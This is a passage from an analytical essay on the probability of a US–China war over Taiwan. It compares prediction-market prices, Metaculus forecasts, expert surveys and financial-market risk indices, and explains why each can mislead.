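| Offensive to take any part of Taiwan | 2027 | Benzinga, from Polymarket | December 2025 | $25.4 million traded by April 2026 | 12% |
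| US military response if China invades | 2035 | McGuire and Ottinger, from Metaculus | 2025 | over 1,200 forecasters | 62% |

The two Metaculus forecasts of direct war agree fairly well. A 2.5% chance over the 13 months to the end of 2026 works out to 2.3% a year, close to the 1.8% a year implied by the forecast for 2035. Another Metaculus question, with a deadline of 2050, is hard to reconcile with the 2035 forecast. Its 60 forecasters also gave 15% in November 2025, which would mean no risk between 2035 and 2050. Hardly anyone can believe that, so the 60 are probably a more optimistic group than the 575 who forecast for 2035.

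The question that replaced Barnett's covers war between any two great powers. Its median forecast was April 2045, with a one-in-four chance of war before July 2035, or about 3% a year up to 2035. It should give a higher rate than a question about the United States and China alone, but only 19 people had answered it.

The invasion question has several deadlines, so it shows how forecasters expect the risk to change over time. In July 2025 users gave a 5% chance of an invasion before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. On these forecasts, the chance that no invasion has happened falls from 95% to 80% over 2026 and 2027, which is an annual hazard of −ln(0.80/0.95)/2, or 8.6%. The same calculation gives 6.7% a year for 2028 and 2029, and 3.4% a year from 2030 to 2034.

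So these forecasters expected the danger to be greatest soon and to fall by more than half by the early 2030s. If they expected AGI to arrive in the early 2030s and make an invasion much more likely, they should have forecast a rising danger in those years. They may expect AGI earlier, or they may have given it little thought and concentrated on China's military preparations, for which American officials have often named 2027 as a target.

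American officials have since become less worried about the near term. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* reported in October 2026 that purges in the Chinese military had probably delayed an invasion past 2027. The officials thought Beijing might become more inclined to use force from 2028 if Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term in a row. If they are right, 8.6% a year was too high for 2026 and 2027, but that doesn't lower the risk in later years.

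The long-range forecast may not have moved much. In June 2026 the 19 users who answered Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China renounced force and 41% if it didn't. China is very unlikely to renounce force, so their overall forecast must be close to 41%.

### Why a "no" at 95 cents may not be worth buying

Suppose "yes" on a war contract costs 5 cents and "no" costs 95, and the deadline is a year away. A trader who is sure there will be no war can turn 95 cents into a dollar, a return of 5.3%. But the 95 cents stay locked up for the year unless the trader sells early, and in a savings account paying 4% they would grow to 98.8 cents with no risk.

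The "no" must therefore have at least a 98.8% chance of paying out. If the trader thinks the chance of war is 1%, the expected payout is 99 cents, only 0.2 cents more than the savings account would give, with a 1% risk of losing everything. If the trader thinks it is 2%, the savings account is better. So the price can stay at 5% even if every well-informed trader believes the true chance is between 1.2% and 5%.

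With q for the chance of war, r for the interest rate and t for the years to the deadline, buying "no" at 95 cents makes sense only if

1 − q > 0.95 × (1 + r)^t

When the market price of war is 5%, a trader betting against it pays 95 cents for a contract that returns $1 if there is no war. At 4% interest, 95 cents in savings would grow to about $1.03 in two years, so the bet does worse than savings even if war is impossible. If the contract takes more than about 16 months to resolve, a 5% price is therefore compatible with a true probability of zero.

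The same reasoning applies to the 12% chance that Polymarket traders gave an attack on Taiwan during 2026. A "No" share cost about 88 cents a year before the deadline, and 88 cents invested at 4% interest would have grown to 91.5 cents by then. Buying "No" therefore made sense only for traders who put the chance of an attack below 8.5%. That is almost the same as the annual chance of a full-scale invasion that Metaculus forecast, averaged over 2026 and 2027. The agreement may be partly luck, because Polymarket's contract also covers small islands, which should make its probability somewhat higher.

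Polymarket pays interest on some long-running markets, which can remove this cost. The listing for *Will China invade Taiwan by March 31, 2026?* on Polyguana, a site that tracks Polymarket, carried an "Earn 4%" tag. If safe savings also pay 4%, a trader gives up nothing by waiting, and the break-even probability goes back to 5%. The lock-up is therefore a good explanation for high prices only where Polymarket pays less interest than traders could earn elsewhere.

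For the price to stay too high, people also have to keep buying "yes". Economists who study betting on horses have long found a longshot bias, meaning that gamblers pay too much for bets on horses that are unlikely to win. People may enjoy a small chance of a large win, or find it hard to tell a 1% chance from a 5% one. A war contract also offers a small chance of a large win. The Prediction Report (2025) describes a user who reportedly staked $120,000 on an invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and stood to collect $1.5 million. Normally other traders would sell to such buyers until the price fell, but the lock-up makes selling less attractive.

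Some people may buy "yes" as insurance. An investor with shares in Taiwanese chipmakers could sensibly pay 5 cents for a 3% chance of a dollar, because the dollar would arrive when the shares collapsed. But a "yes" on nuclear war is nearly worthless even to someone who expects one, since they might not survive to collect the money. Market prices are therefore more likely to be too high for a blockade or a limited clash, and too low for a nuclear war.

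### Thin trading, disputes and inside information

Total trading volume can make a market look larger than it is, because it counts every resale of the same contract. By April 2026, Polymarket had recorded 33,872 traders and $25.4 million in trades on an invasion of Taiwan by the end of the year, but the liquidity, roughly the money available to trade, was about $950,000. The market on a US–China clash was far smaller, with 566 traders and $38,000 in liquidity, so its 7% is much weaker evidence than the invasion price.

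In a market that thin, one person can move the price. Value The Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* estimated in April 2026 that $9,148 would have moved the price of the contract on an invasion by the end of June five percentage points. The contract was then trading at 2.6 cents, so one buyer could have roughly tripled its price. The jump would probably not last if other traders were paying attention, but it could last long enough for news outlets to report it.

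Traders also have to predict how the platform will settle the contract. According to Horvitz, most Polymarket contracts settle automatically, but if someone objects, holders of a digital token called UMA decide the outcome. The invasion contract leaves a lot open to dispute. It requires an offensive "intended to establish control" over some of Taiwan's territory, and official confirmation may come from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of the Security Council. If Chinese forces landed on a small island, China might call it a police operation while Taiwan called it an invasion.

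Even a small risk of a wrong settlement matters at these prices. If a trader sees a 1% chance that the token holders will settle on "yes" without a real invasion, the break-even probability in the one-year example falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. Settlement is also a problem on regulated exchanges. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi faced a backlash over a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, and then wrote a rule for settling contracts after a death into a CFTC filing.

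Some traders may know about an attack before it happens. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a sharp rise in bets on a war with Iran about an hour before the American strikes began. Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reports that large bets on unlikely military events win 52% of the time on Polymarket. If those traders had only public information and the prices were about right, they would win far less than half the time. Skill might account for part of their success, but leaks of classified plans are an obvious explanation.

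Inside information makes a price more accurate in the last hours before an attack. It is much less useful for a forecast several years ahead, because usually nobody has yet decided whether to attack. It may also make prices less accurate in quiet times. Anyone who sells "yes" at 5 cents risks selling to an official who has seen the orders. A careful seller will therefore ask for more or leave the market, and either response keeps the price of an unlikely war above its true probability.

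### Do invasion, intervention and war fit together?

If the Metaculus forecasts are consistent, multiplying the chance of an invasion by the chance that the United States responds should give the chance of both. McGuire and Ottinger report 37% for an invasion within ten years and 62% for a US response:

0.37 × 0.62 = 0.23

This calculation doesn't assume that the two events are independent, because the 62% is conditional on China invading. It gives 23%, while Metaculus users gave 15% for a direct US–China war before 2035. A US–China war could also start in other ways, such as a collision in the South China Sea or an attempt to break a blockade, and counting them would widen the gap.

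The forecasts come from different months, but the dates don't explain why they disagree. In January 2025, 784 forecasters put the chance of the invasion at 34%, and the most recent forecast for a US response was 65%. Multiplying the two gives 22%, while the forecast for direct war in December 2024 was only 9%. Multiplying the July 2025 forecast of 41% for an invasion by a 62% chance of a response gives 25%, compared with 15% for war in a forecast made four months later. The gap was larger in the earlier period.

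The definitions explain more. Metaculus' *US Response If China Invades Taiwan 2035* sets a low bar for American involvement. Any physical attack on Chinese ships, infrastructure, soldiers or civilians, even a covert assassination, counts if the president or a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it in retaliation for the invasion. Cyberattacks don't count. The question requires no battle deaths, whereas the war question requires 1,000.

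The 23% would fall to 15% only if about a third of American responses stayed below 1,000 deaths. If three points of the 15% came from wars that began somewhere other than Taiwan, nearly half of the responses would have to stay below that number. That seems high. China would have landed at least 1,000 troops or started something that major newspapers called a full-scale invasion, and sinking a few transport ships could kill 1,000 people in a day. But a president who wanted to respond without starting a major war might order a single strike and stop.

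The deadlines account for very little. A US response counts if it comes within 365 days of an invasion, so if the invasion came late in 2034, the response or most of the deaths could come after the war question had closed. But the July 2025 forecasts imply only about a 2% chance of an invasion in 2034. Even if every such war came too late to count, the effect would be just over one percentage point (2% times 62%).

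The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered and when. More than twice as many people forecast the US response as forecast the war. They also had less reason to keep their forecasts up to date, because Metaculus will annul the US response question and score nobody on it if China does not invade before 2035. Annulment is the more likely outcome, according to users' own invasion forecast.

On a related question, *If there are 100 deaths in conflict between China and Taiwan*, Metaculus users in October 2024 gave an 80% chance that allied nations would give Taiwan direct military support. This is higher than the 62%, but the two need not conflict, because the 80% forecast covers any ally and runs to 2050. Both forecasts show that Metaculus users expect Taiwan to get help, but McGuire and Ottinger think these users are too confident of this under the Trump administration.

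McGuire, who ranked 73rd of more than 42,000 users on Metaculus, puts the chance of an invasion at 25% and the chance of American involvement if one happens at 50%. He does not go lower on involvement because China might attack American forces first to gain time. Multiplying his two numbers gives 12.5%, so a total of 15% would leave 2.5 percentage points for wars that start in other ways. If the users' 62% for an American response is right instead, the chance of an invasion would have to be about 24% to give a 15% chance of war, assuming that every response became a war.

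The nuclear forecasts are also loosely related to this chain. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger multiply the users' 37% for an invasion by 50% for intervention and 5% for nuclear escalation, and get 0.9%. The 28 Metaculus forecasters who answered the nuclear question gave 1.5% by 2035. If the chance of war is 15%, their figure implies that about one US–China war in ten would turn nuclear, twice the 5% used in *Formosa*.

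The 44.5% chance that Metaculus users gave for a conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 is also hard to reconcile with the 15% chance that 60 forecasters gave for a war by then. If both are right, about two out of three conflicts that killed 100 people would end before they became wars. This is possible, because leaders on both sides would have strong reasons to stop after a first deadly battle. But only 79 people made the first forecast, and half of them gave between 25% and 53%. If the chance of such a conflict were 25% and the chance of war were still 15%, most such conflicts would become wars.

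## What do surveys of scholars and security practitioners say?

Surveys of foreign-policy experts often produce more alarming numbers than forecasting platforms do. For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked 447 strategists and foresight practitioners in late 2025 what they expected over the next ten years. Seventy percent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force, and more than 40% expected a world war. In July 2025, Metaculus users had put the chance of a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2035 at 41%.

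But the 70% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Most expert surveys count how many respondents agree that something will happen or call it likely, and few ask them for its probability. In one study of nuclear war that did, the experts' median estimate was a 5% chance of a war killing at least ten million people by 2045.

### What 70% agreement means

Suppose every member of a panel thinks there is a 55% chance that China will attack Taiwan. If a survey asks whether they agree that China will attack, 100% will say yes. If they all thought the chance was 45%, none would.

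Even if respondents agree only when they put the chance above 50%, a result of 70% says little about their average probability. The average is lowest if the 70% who agree are barely above 50% and everyone else thinks an attack is impossible. It is highest if those who agree are certain and everyone else is at 50%:

- lowest: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 0% = 35%
- highest: 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%

The Atlantic Council's respondents could therefore be slightly less worried about Taiwan than Metaculus users, or twice as worried. Forty percent of them expected a world war, and the same calculation gives an average probability between 20% and 70%.

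Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose respondents' probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and respondents agree when their probability is above 50%. If the average probability rose from 50% to 56%, agreement would rise from 50% to 65%. Agreement changes more than the average probability because many respondents are close to the 50% threshold.

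Respondents who "somewhat agree" that China will attack may mean only that the danger is serious, not that an attack is more likely than not. In late 2025, 70% of the Atlantic Council's respondents agreed, but only 21% strongly agreed, so most of those who agreed chose the weaker answer.

Expert agreement on whether an event will happen is least useful when the event is unlikely. If every expert put the chance of a US–China war by 2035 at 15%, as Metaculus users did, none would say they expected one, and the same would be true if they all put it at 1%.

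### The Atlantic Council's four surveys

The Atlantic Council has asked about Taiwan every year since 2022. *Welcome to 2033*, by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, reports that 70% of 167 respondents agreed in the first survey. Agreement fell to 50% in 2023, then rose to 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The Atlantic Council took the rise since 2023 as "signaling an increasing likelihood of this scenario materializing", but it only returned agreement to its 2022 level.

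The latest rise, from 65% to 70%, could easily be due to chance. With two random samples of this size, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, and these samples are not random. The share who strongly agree is better evidence of growing concern. It rose from 12% in the first survey to 15% in the next two and 21% in the latest.

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) introduced the question about a world war, which it defined as a multifront conflict among great powers. This definition has no minimum number of deaths, whereas Metaculus requires ten million. The report surveyed 357 people, and 40% expected such a war by 2035. Of those, 79% also expected China to attack Taiwan, so 32% of all respondents expected both. Since 65% of all respondents expected an attack, about half of that group did not expect a world war.

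A year later, 43% of those who expected a world war, or about one in six of all respondents, thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Another 25% of those who expected a war named Eastern Europe, and 13% named the Middle East.

The answers about nuclear weapons are harder to explain. In late 2024, 48% of respondents expected someone to use one within ten years. In late 2025 only 22% did, although the share expecting a world war had not fallen. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Council, suggests that people may have become less worried about Russia using one in Ukraine. That may be right, but a ten-year forecast should rarely halve in a year. The answers probably depend heavily on recent news, on who responded, or on how the Council asked the question.

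In 2024 Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat whom the Council cites, put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30%. He would presumably have said no if the Council had asked him whether he expected a world war.

In the latest survey, 58% of respondents also expected AGI by 2036, with AGI defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. Since 70% expected an attack on Taiwan, at least 28% must have expected both. We can't tell from this overlap whether they thought AGI would make an attack more likely.

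### Other questions about Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, surveys specialists on China and Taiwan. For its 2022 survey, CSIS recruited 28 former senior US officials, 23 former government analysts and 13 academics and think-tank experts. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of its December 2025 survey.

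Kavanagh's *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (2025) describes a survey run in early 2025 by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project polls international relations scholars. William & Mary's *Does Ukraine Offer Lessons for Taiwan?* reports a result from the poll that TRIP ran just after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

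| Source | Date of survey | Respondents | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William & Mary | March 2022 | 866 scholars | China uses force against Taiwan in the coming year | over 70% did not expect it |
| CSIS | August–September 2022 | 64 specialists | Amphibious invasion within ten years | 8% likely, 63% possible, 27% unlikely |
| Aylward and colleagues | Autumn 2022 | 167 strategists | China tries to retake Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% agreed |
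| Kavanagh | January–March 2025 | 51 specialists | Invasion within five years | about 85% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Atlantic Council | November–December 2025 | 447 strategists | China tries to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% agreed |
| Lin and colleagues | December 2025 | 79 specialists | US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years | 41% said the risk was higher than a year earlier, 24% lower |

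In the second half of 2022, 70% of one panel agreed that China would use force within ten years, while only about one in ten members of the CSIS panel called an invasion likely or very likely. Part of the difference comes from the CSIS scale, which had "possible" in the middle. Respondents who put the chance at 20% or at 55% could both choose that answer.

The events also differed. China could try to take Taiwan with a blockade and missiles, without landing an army. The CSIS specialists thought such lesser uses of force were more likely than an invasion. Just over half thought China was likely or very likely to escalate without invading, for example with a blockade, and 56% said the same of a collision or other military accident.

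Defense Priorities' *Expert Survey* asked for the "likelihood of a Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years" on a four-point scale with no middle option. Nobody chose "very likely". The different time limits explain some of the apparent contradiction with the Atlantic Council's 65% a few months earlier. A person who sees a 35% chance of invasion over five years should call it unlikely. If the risk stays constant, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.65², or 58%, so the same person should agree that China will invade within ten. The same holds for any five-year estimate between 30% and 50%.

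Kavanagh suggests that military commanders sound more worried than her respondents because they need to persuade Congress to fund their forces. The evidence from other surveys is mixed. In the Atlantic Council's first survey, 88% of government employees expected an attack on Taiwan, but the sample included only about 26 such employees. In the CSIS survey of the same year, former senior officials were less alarmed than the other specialists, and none called an invasion likely.

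### Answers that depend on a condition or a comparison

Some of the most striking percentages depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts in late 2023 about what China might do in the next five years. Assuming that Beijing's goal was to force unification immediately, about 80% of each group thought a blockade with heavy use of force was likely, and 77% of the Taiwanese experts thought an invasion was likely. The researchers did not ask how likely Beijing was to adopt that goal, so these answers can't be converted into a probability of war. Only 27% of the Americans and 17% of the Taiwanese thought China was then capable of invading.

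Among the same experts, 96% of the Americans were at least moderately confident that the US military would intervene if China invaded within five years. Kavanagh's respondents were much less sure in early 2025, when she asked what the United States would do if China invaded without first striking American bases. Almost 90% thought the United States was unlikely to stay out entirely, but they were divided over whether it would send troops or only weapons and other aid.

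The condition about bases explains part of the difference, since an attack on them would make it hard for a president to stay out. Donald Trump's return to office may explain more. In the CSIS survey of December 2025, 68% agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year before. Metaculus users put the chance of an American response at 62%, between these two results, though their question also counts a single retaliatory strike as a response.

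Only the last question in the table is about direct US–China war, and it asks whether the risk has changed, not how high it is. More respondents thought the risk had risen than fallen, but a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% both count as "higher". TRIP used a similar question in March 2022, when 46.2% of the scholars thought China was "no more or less likely" to use force against Taiwan in the next year, according to Taiwan News. Such answers show which way opinion is moving, but they give no baseline from which to calculate a probability.

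### Likelihood and impact

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) runs the best-known survey of conflict risks. Every November it asks experts to rate thirty possible conflicts on how likely they are in the coming year and how much they would affect American interests. More than 600 American experts took part in the 2026 edition, according to CFR's announcement of the results.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* reports that the experts gave 28 of the 30 conflicts at least a 50% chance of happening or escalating in 2026. One of the 28 was a crisis between China and Taiwan, which they also expected to have a high impact. They considered the other two conflicts unlikely, including an armed confrontation in the South China Sea. If the experts are well calibrated, at least 14 of the 28 should happen or escalate.

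Asked a month later where the risk of Chinese military escalation in 2026 was highest, 43% of the CSIS specialists named the South China Sea and 33% named the Taiwan Strait. This differs from the earlier result, but the two can be reconciled if the specialists were thinking of rammings and water cannon, which might not amount to an armed confrontation.

CFR's likelihood scale is too coarse to be much use for estimating the risk of great-power war. Since the other 28 conflicts were at 50% or more, a "low" likelihood seems to cover everything below that. A war with a 2% chance of starting this year would then get the same rating as a skirmish with a 40% chance. The impact scale is also coarse, with American strikes in Venezuela and a crisis over Taiwan both rated "high".

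Multiplying ratings like these does not give the expected harm. A 50% chance of a conflict that kills 1,000 people means 500 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a war that kills ten million means 100,000. On CFR's scale, the first conflict would rate as more likely, and the second as at most one or two steps worse in impact. The survey can still help officials decide where to direct their attention, which is what CFR designed it for.

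Adding steps to the answer scale helps only a little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, which looks ahead to 2035, uses a questionnaire with a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One expert may still use "unlikely" for 5% and another for 40%.

Short labels are also easy to misreport. The 2025 edition drew 680 responses, and its experts saw a moderate likelihood that Chinese pressure on Taiwan would lead to a severe crisis involving the United States. But the Taipei Times (2025) opened its story by reporting a moderate likelihood of a cross-strait war. A blockade or a tense standoff would be a severe crisis, but neither has to lead to war.

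### Who answers

TRIP comes closest to surveying a whole profession. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2022) tried to contact every international relations scholar at an American college or university. They contacted 4,598 people for the March 2022 poll, and 19% replied. Most of these scholars do not specialise in China. The polls also follow the news, so they do not cover Taiwan regularly. For example, *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covered the war with Iran.

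Response rates can be even lower. In 2020, Princeton's Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance and two other universities surveyed scholars about their expectations for international cooperation and conflict. Of the 17,437 people contacted, 2,021 (11.6%) replied. The American respondents resembled the profession in gender, academic rank and type of university, which is reassuring, but people who worry about war may be more willing to answer questions about it than colleagues of the same age and rank who don't.

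Kavanagh had a better response rate, 31%, from a list of 162 experts that she compiled from congressional commission testimony, journal articles, and the staff of think tanks and universities. But 111 of them did not answer, and if they were evenly divided on whether an invasion was likely, the share calling it unlikely would fall from 85% to 61%.

The CSIS panels are smaller and chosen by invitation, so their value depends on the quality of the people invited. Many are former officials or well-known scholars of the Chinese military. The panels also often include the same people. Of the 47 American respondents CSIS named in late 2023, 31 had also been named in 2022. Agreement between two such surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

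The Atlantic Council draws its respondents from its own network. About three-quarters of the latest group were men, and a similar share were over 50. The group included 231 American citizens, two Taiwanese and one Chinese. A war over Taiwan would probably begin with a decision in Beijing, but these surveys mostly record what Americans think Beijing will decide. When CSIS asked Taiwanese experts, their answers sometimes differed greatly from the Americans'. If the United States intervened and the war dragged on, 44% of the American experts thought China would be willing to use nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of the Taiwanese.

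Nobody scores these respondents' answers for accuracy, so they lose nothing by exaggerating. Some may also want the public to be more worried. Markus Garlauskas, who directs the Atlantic Council's work on Indo-Pacific security, called the higher agreement in 2024 a hopeful sign, because a sense of threat might lead Taiwan and the United States to prepare. That is a reasonable view of policy, but it gives someone who thinks the chance of an attack is 40% a reason to tick "agree".

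### Asking experts for a probability

The study described in *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Belfer Center seminar at Harvard, avoids most of these wording problems. In a two-part survey, experts on the subject and superforecasters estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe that causes at least ten million deaths by 2045. Both groups also judged how particular political developments and policies would change that probability.

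The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, equivalent to annual probabilities of roughly 0.26% and 0.05% over about twenty years. Nearly everyone in both groups would presumably have answered no to a yes-or-no question, which would have hidden both the difference between the groups and the seriousness of the risk. A 5% chance of at least ten million deaths is an expected loss of at least 500,000 lives.

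Experts know more about nuclear forces and doctrine, while superforecasters have better records on questions that have already resolved. Waiting will do little to settle which group is right. The experts put the chance of no such war by 2045 at 95%, and the superforecasters put it at 99%. If no such war occurs by then, someone who started out trusting the two groups equally would give the experts about 49% of their trust and the superforecasters about 51%.

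Because respondents gave numbers, the study could also compare policies by how much they would reduce the risk. A crisis communication system shared by several countries ranked highest. Two much-discussed reforms, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them, seemed less important.

The 5% measures a different risk from great-power war. It would include a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed ten million people, even if the United States and China stayed out, but it would exclude a conventional war between the United States and China, however many people died. Metaculus users give a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan before 2035. That is about 0.17% a year, which falls between the two groups' annual rates. The three estimates are therefore similar in size, although the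 Metaculus question covers fewer countries and has no threshold of ten million deaths.

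## What do financial markets and risk indices show?

Newspapers and financial markets provide daily, indirect evidence about the risk of war. Researchers build risk indices by counting newspaper articles about threats and fighting. Analysts also try to estimate the probability of war from the prices of shares, bonds and currencies that would lose value in one. Neither approach is precise enough to test the crowd forecasts. For example, the share price of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is compatible with either a 10% or a 41% chance of a Chinese invasion.

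### Counting articles about threats

Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) introduced the standard index of this kind in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*. They search newspapers for articles that contain certain combinations of words, such as a word for war close to a word for threat. They then calculate these articles' share of all articles and rescale it so that the average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. A reading of 150 means that the share was 50% above that average. The main index uses ten newspapers and starts in 1985, while a historical version uses three and goes back to 1900. The historical version rises sharply around the two world wars, at the start of the Korean War and during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but also after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

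The index has separate versions for threats and acts. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century* (Gonçalves, Melone and Ricciardi, 2026) found that the threats index closely tracks how much risk investors see in the world and where they put their money. The acts index had weaker and less stable links to both.

*Geopolitical Risk Indices* (2026), a summary of figures from the Chinese data service iFinD, reports that the overall index fell from 168 in January 2026 to 117 in February, when the threats index was 150 and the acts index was 84. The daily index reached 369 on 1 March, almost certainly because of the war with Iran, in which no two great powers fought each other.

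Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant articles, such as those about a "trade war". To reduce such errors, *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) uses a language model to score each of about five million articles from three American newspapers for geopolitical risk.

### Indices for China and Taiwan

Caldara and Iacoviello also publish indices for 44 countries. An article counts towards a country's index if it meets the general criteria and names the country or one of its major cities. They note that these indices reflect an American perspective. The indices also don't show who might fight whom, since an article about the war with Iran that mentions Beijing's reaction could raise the index for China.

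Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* comes closer to measuring tension between two sides. It uses each country's own press and has separate indices for coverage of risks linked to China, Russia, the Middle East and North Africa, and the West. But it groups the United States with Europe, Canada and Australia as the West, so it does not show coverage of risks linked to the United States alone.

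*People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, is probably a better guide to Chinese intentions than American newspapers are. Researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University trained a language model on its articles from before and during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995, then tested the model on events from 2022 to 2024. They hypothesize that a crisis becomes more likely when the newspaper's language about Taiwan grows more tense. This is plausible because the party controls the newspaper, but a model trained on one crisis may not detect the signs of a different one.

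Banks also publish their own risk indices. Goldman Sachs has a Cross-Strait Risk Index, based on the number of news stories about relations between China and Taiwan, on a scale up to 100. It stood at 100 in May 2026, according to the bank's client note *Taiwan Weekly Kickstart* (So, Moe and colleagues, 2026). In the same week, Taiwan's main share index rose 2.7% to a record high.

### Why coverage is not probability

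A newspaper index can fall while the danger stays the same, because editors favour new events over routine ones. Lowy Institute's *The end of cheap peace in East Asia* describes how a standoff between Chinese and Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands dropped out of the headlines within a day because such encounters have become routine. The index would also miss secret preparations for an attack, and a public threat can raise it even if the threat makes war less likely by deterring the other side.

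*Assessing structural geopolitical risk*, from SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, argues that most existing indices measure events, uncertainty or perceptions and leave out the underlying conditions that make a conflict more likely.

Even a perfect measure of threats would have to be converted into a probability of war. To estimate how often a reading of 150 precedes a great-power war, researchers would need data on many such wars, and the index covers two or three since 1900. The index is not constructed so that a reading of 200 means war is twice as likely as at 100.

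### From a discount to a probability

Prices at least have a unit that analysts can turn into a probability. Suppose a war would cut TSMC's value by 80%, and investors pay 8% less for the shares than they would if war were impossible. If investors care only about the average outcome, the discount d equals the probability p multiplied by the loss L:

p = d/L = 0.08/0.80 = 10%

The answer is very sensitive to both inputs.

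| Loss if war comes | 4% discount | 8% discount | 16% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 30% | 13% | 27% | 53% |

Nobody can observe the discount directly, because TSMC has no equivalent in a safe country. The loss from a war is also a guess. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that war would leave its Taiwanese factories "non-operable" and destroy the company whoever won, according to Fortune (2022). That suggests a loss near 100%, although TSMC now also has factories in Arizona. However, one fund manager quoted in Metrobank's *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* thought investors expected the United States to defend Taiwan strongly because TSMC is so important.

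The discount also covers events milder than an invasion. A 5% chance of an invasion that costs 80% and a 13% chance of a blockade that costs 30% would together produce the same 8% discount.

The period matters as well. Shareholders own a claim on profits for decades, so the 10% is not a chance of war next year. With a constant annual hazard h, an expected return r and dividends that grow at a rate g, the discount is

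d = hL/(r − g + hL)

If r is four percentage points above g, an 8% discount and an 80% loss imply a hazard of only about 0.4% a year.

Analysts can estimate how much a war would lower share prices if people are also betting on the war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, economists compared share prices with the price of a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power. When the implied chance of war rose by ten percentage points, American shares fell by about 1.5%, which suggested that a war would lower them by about 15%. The same method would be much harder to use on TSMC. Even if an invasion would lower TSMC's share price by 80%, a one-point rise in the chance of invasion would lower it by only 0.8%, and it often moves several times as much for other reasons. No one seems to have published an estimate of the chance of a US–China war based on Taiwanese asset prices.

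### Risk-neutral and actual probability

The calculation above assumes that investors don't mind risk. But most people would rather have an extra dollar in a disaster than in good times, so they pay less for a share that would collapse just when they needed the money. The disaster probability taken straight from prices, called the risk-neutral probability, is therefore usually higher than the actual one.

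Let q be the risk-neutral probability, and suppose investors value a dollar k times as much in a war as in peace. The actual probability is then

p = q/(q + k(1 − q))

If q is 10%, the actual probability is 5.3% when k is 2 and 3.6% when k is 3. Nobody knows k for a war over Taiwan. Gonçalves and colleagues found that the threats index helps predict how much more a country's shares will earn than safe assets, which suggests that investors demand higher returns for bearing this kind of risk.

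Other factors lower the estimate. In OODA Loop's summary of the article Metrobank carried, the same fund manager says that after an invasion, trades might never settle and Taiwan's currency could disappear. Investors can therefore only stay away or carry on as usual. If the most worried investors stay away, the others set the price. Taiwan also tightened its limits on short selling in 2026, making it harder for pessimists to bet against the shares.

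### TSMC and the AI boom

Demand for AI chips affects TSMC's value so strongly that it hides any change in war risk. On 6 November 2026, Taiwan's main share index fell by as much as 9%, its largest intraday fall on record, and closed down 4.5%. *떨어지는 반도체주엔 날개가 없다* (Kim, 2026), a Korean report on the sell-off, attributes it to fears that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would bring tighter rules for AI data centres. Someone who attributed the 4.5% fall to war risk, and assumed that a war would cut the index by 80%, would have concluded that the chance of war rose by almost six percentage points in a day. Japan's Nikkei index fell further, by 6%. TSMC lost only 2.4% on the day in August 2022 when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, was about to land in Taiwan.

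A longer fall in share prices can also be mistaken for a rise in war risk. In May 2026 TSMC's shares cost 20.7 times its expected annual earnings. By December the ratio was 15.8, according to China Money Network's *TSMC Faces China Risks as Foreign Investors Retreat From Taiwan Shares* (2026). If war risk explained the whole decline, the chance of war would have gone from zero to about 30% in seven months. But by then American officials had become less worried about war in the near term. A retreat from AI shares and new US limits on chip sales to China are better explanations.

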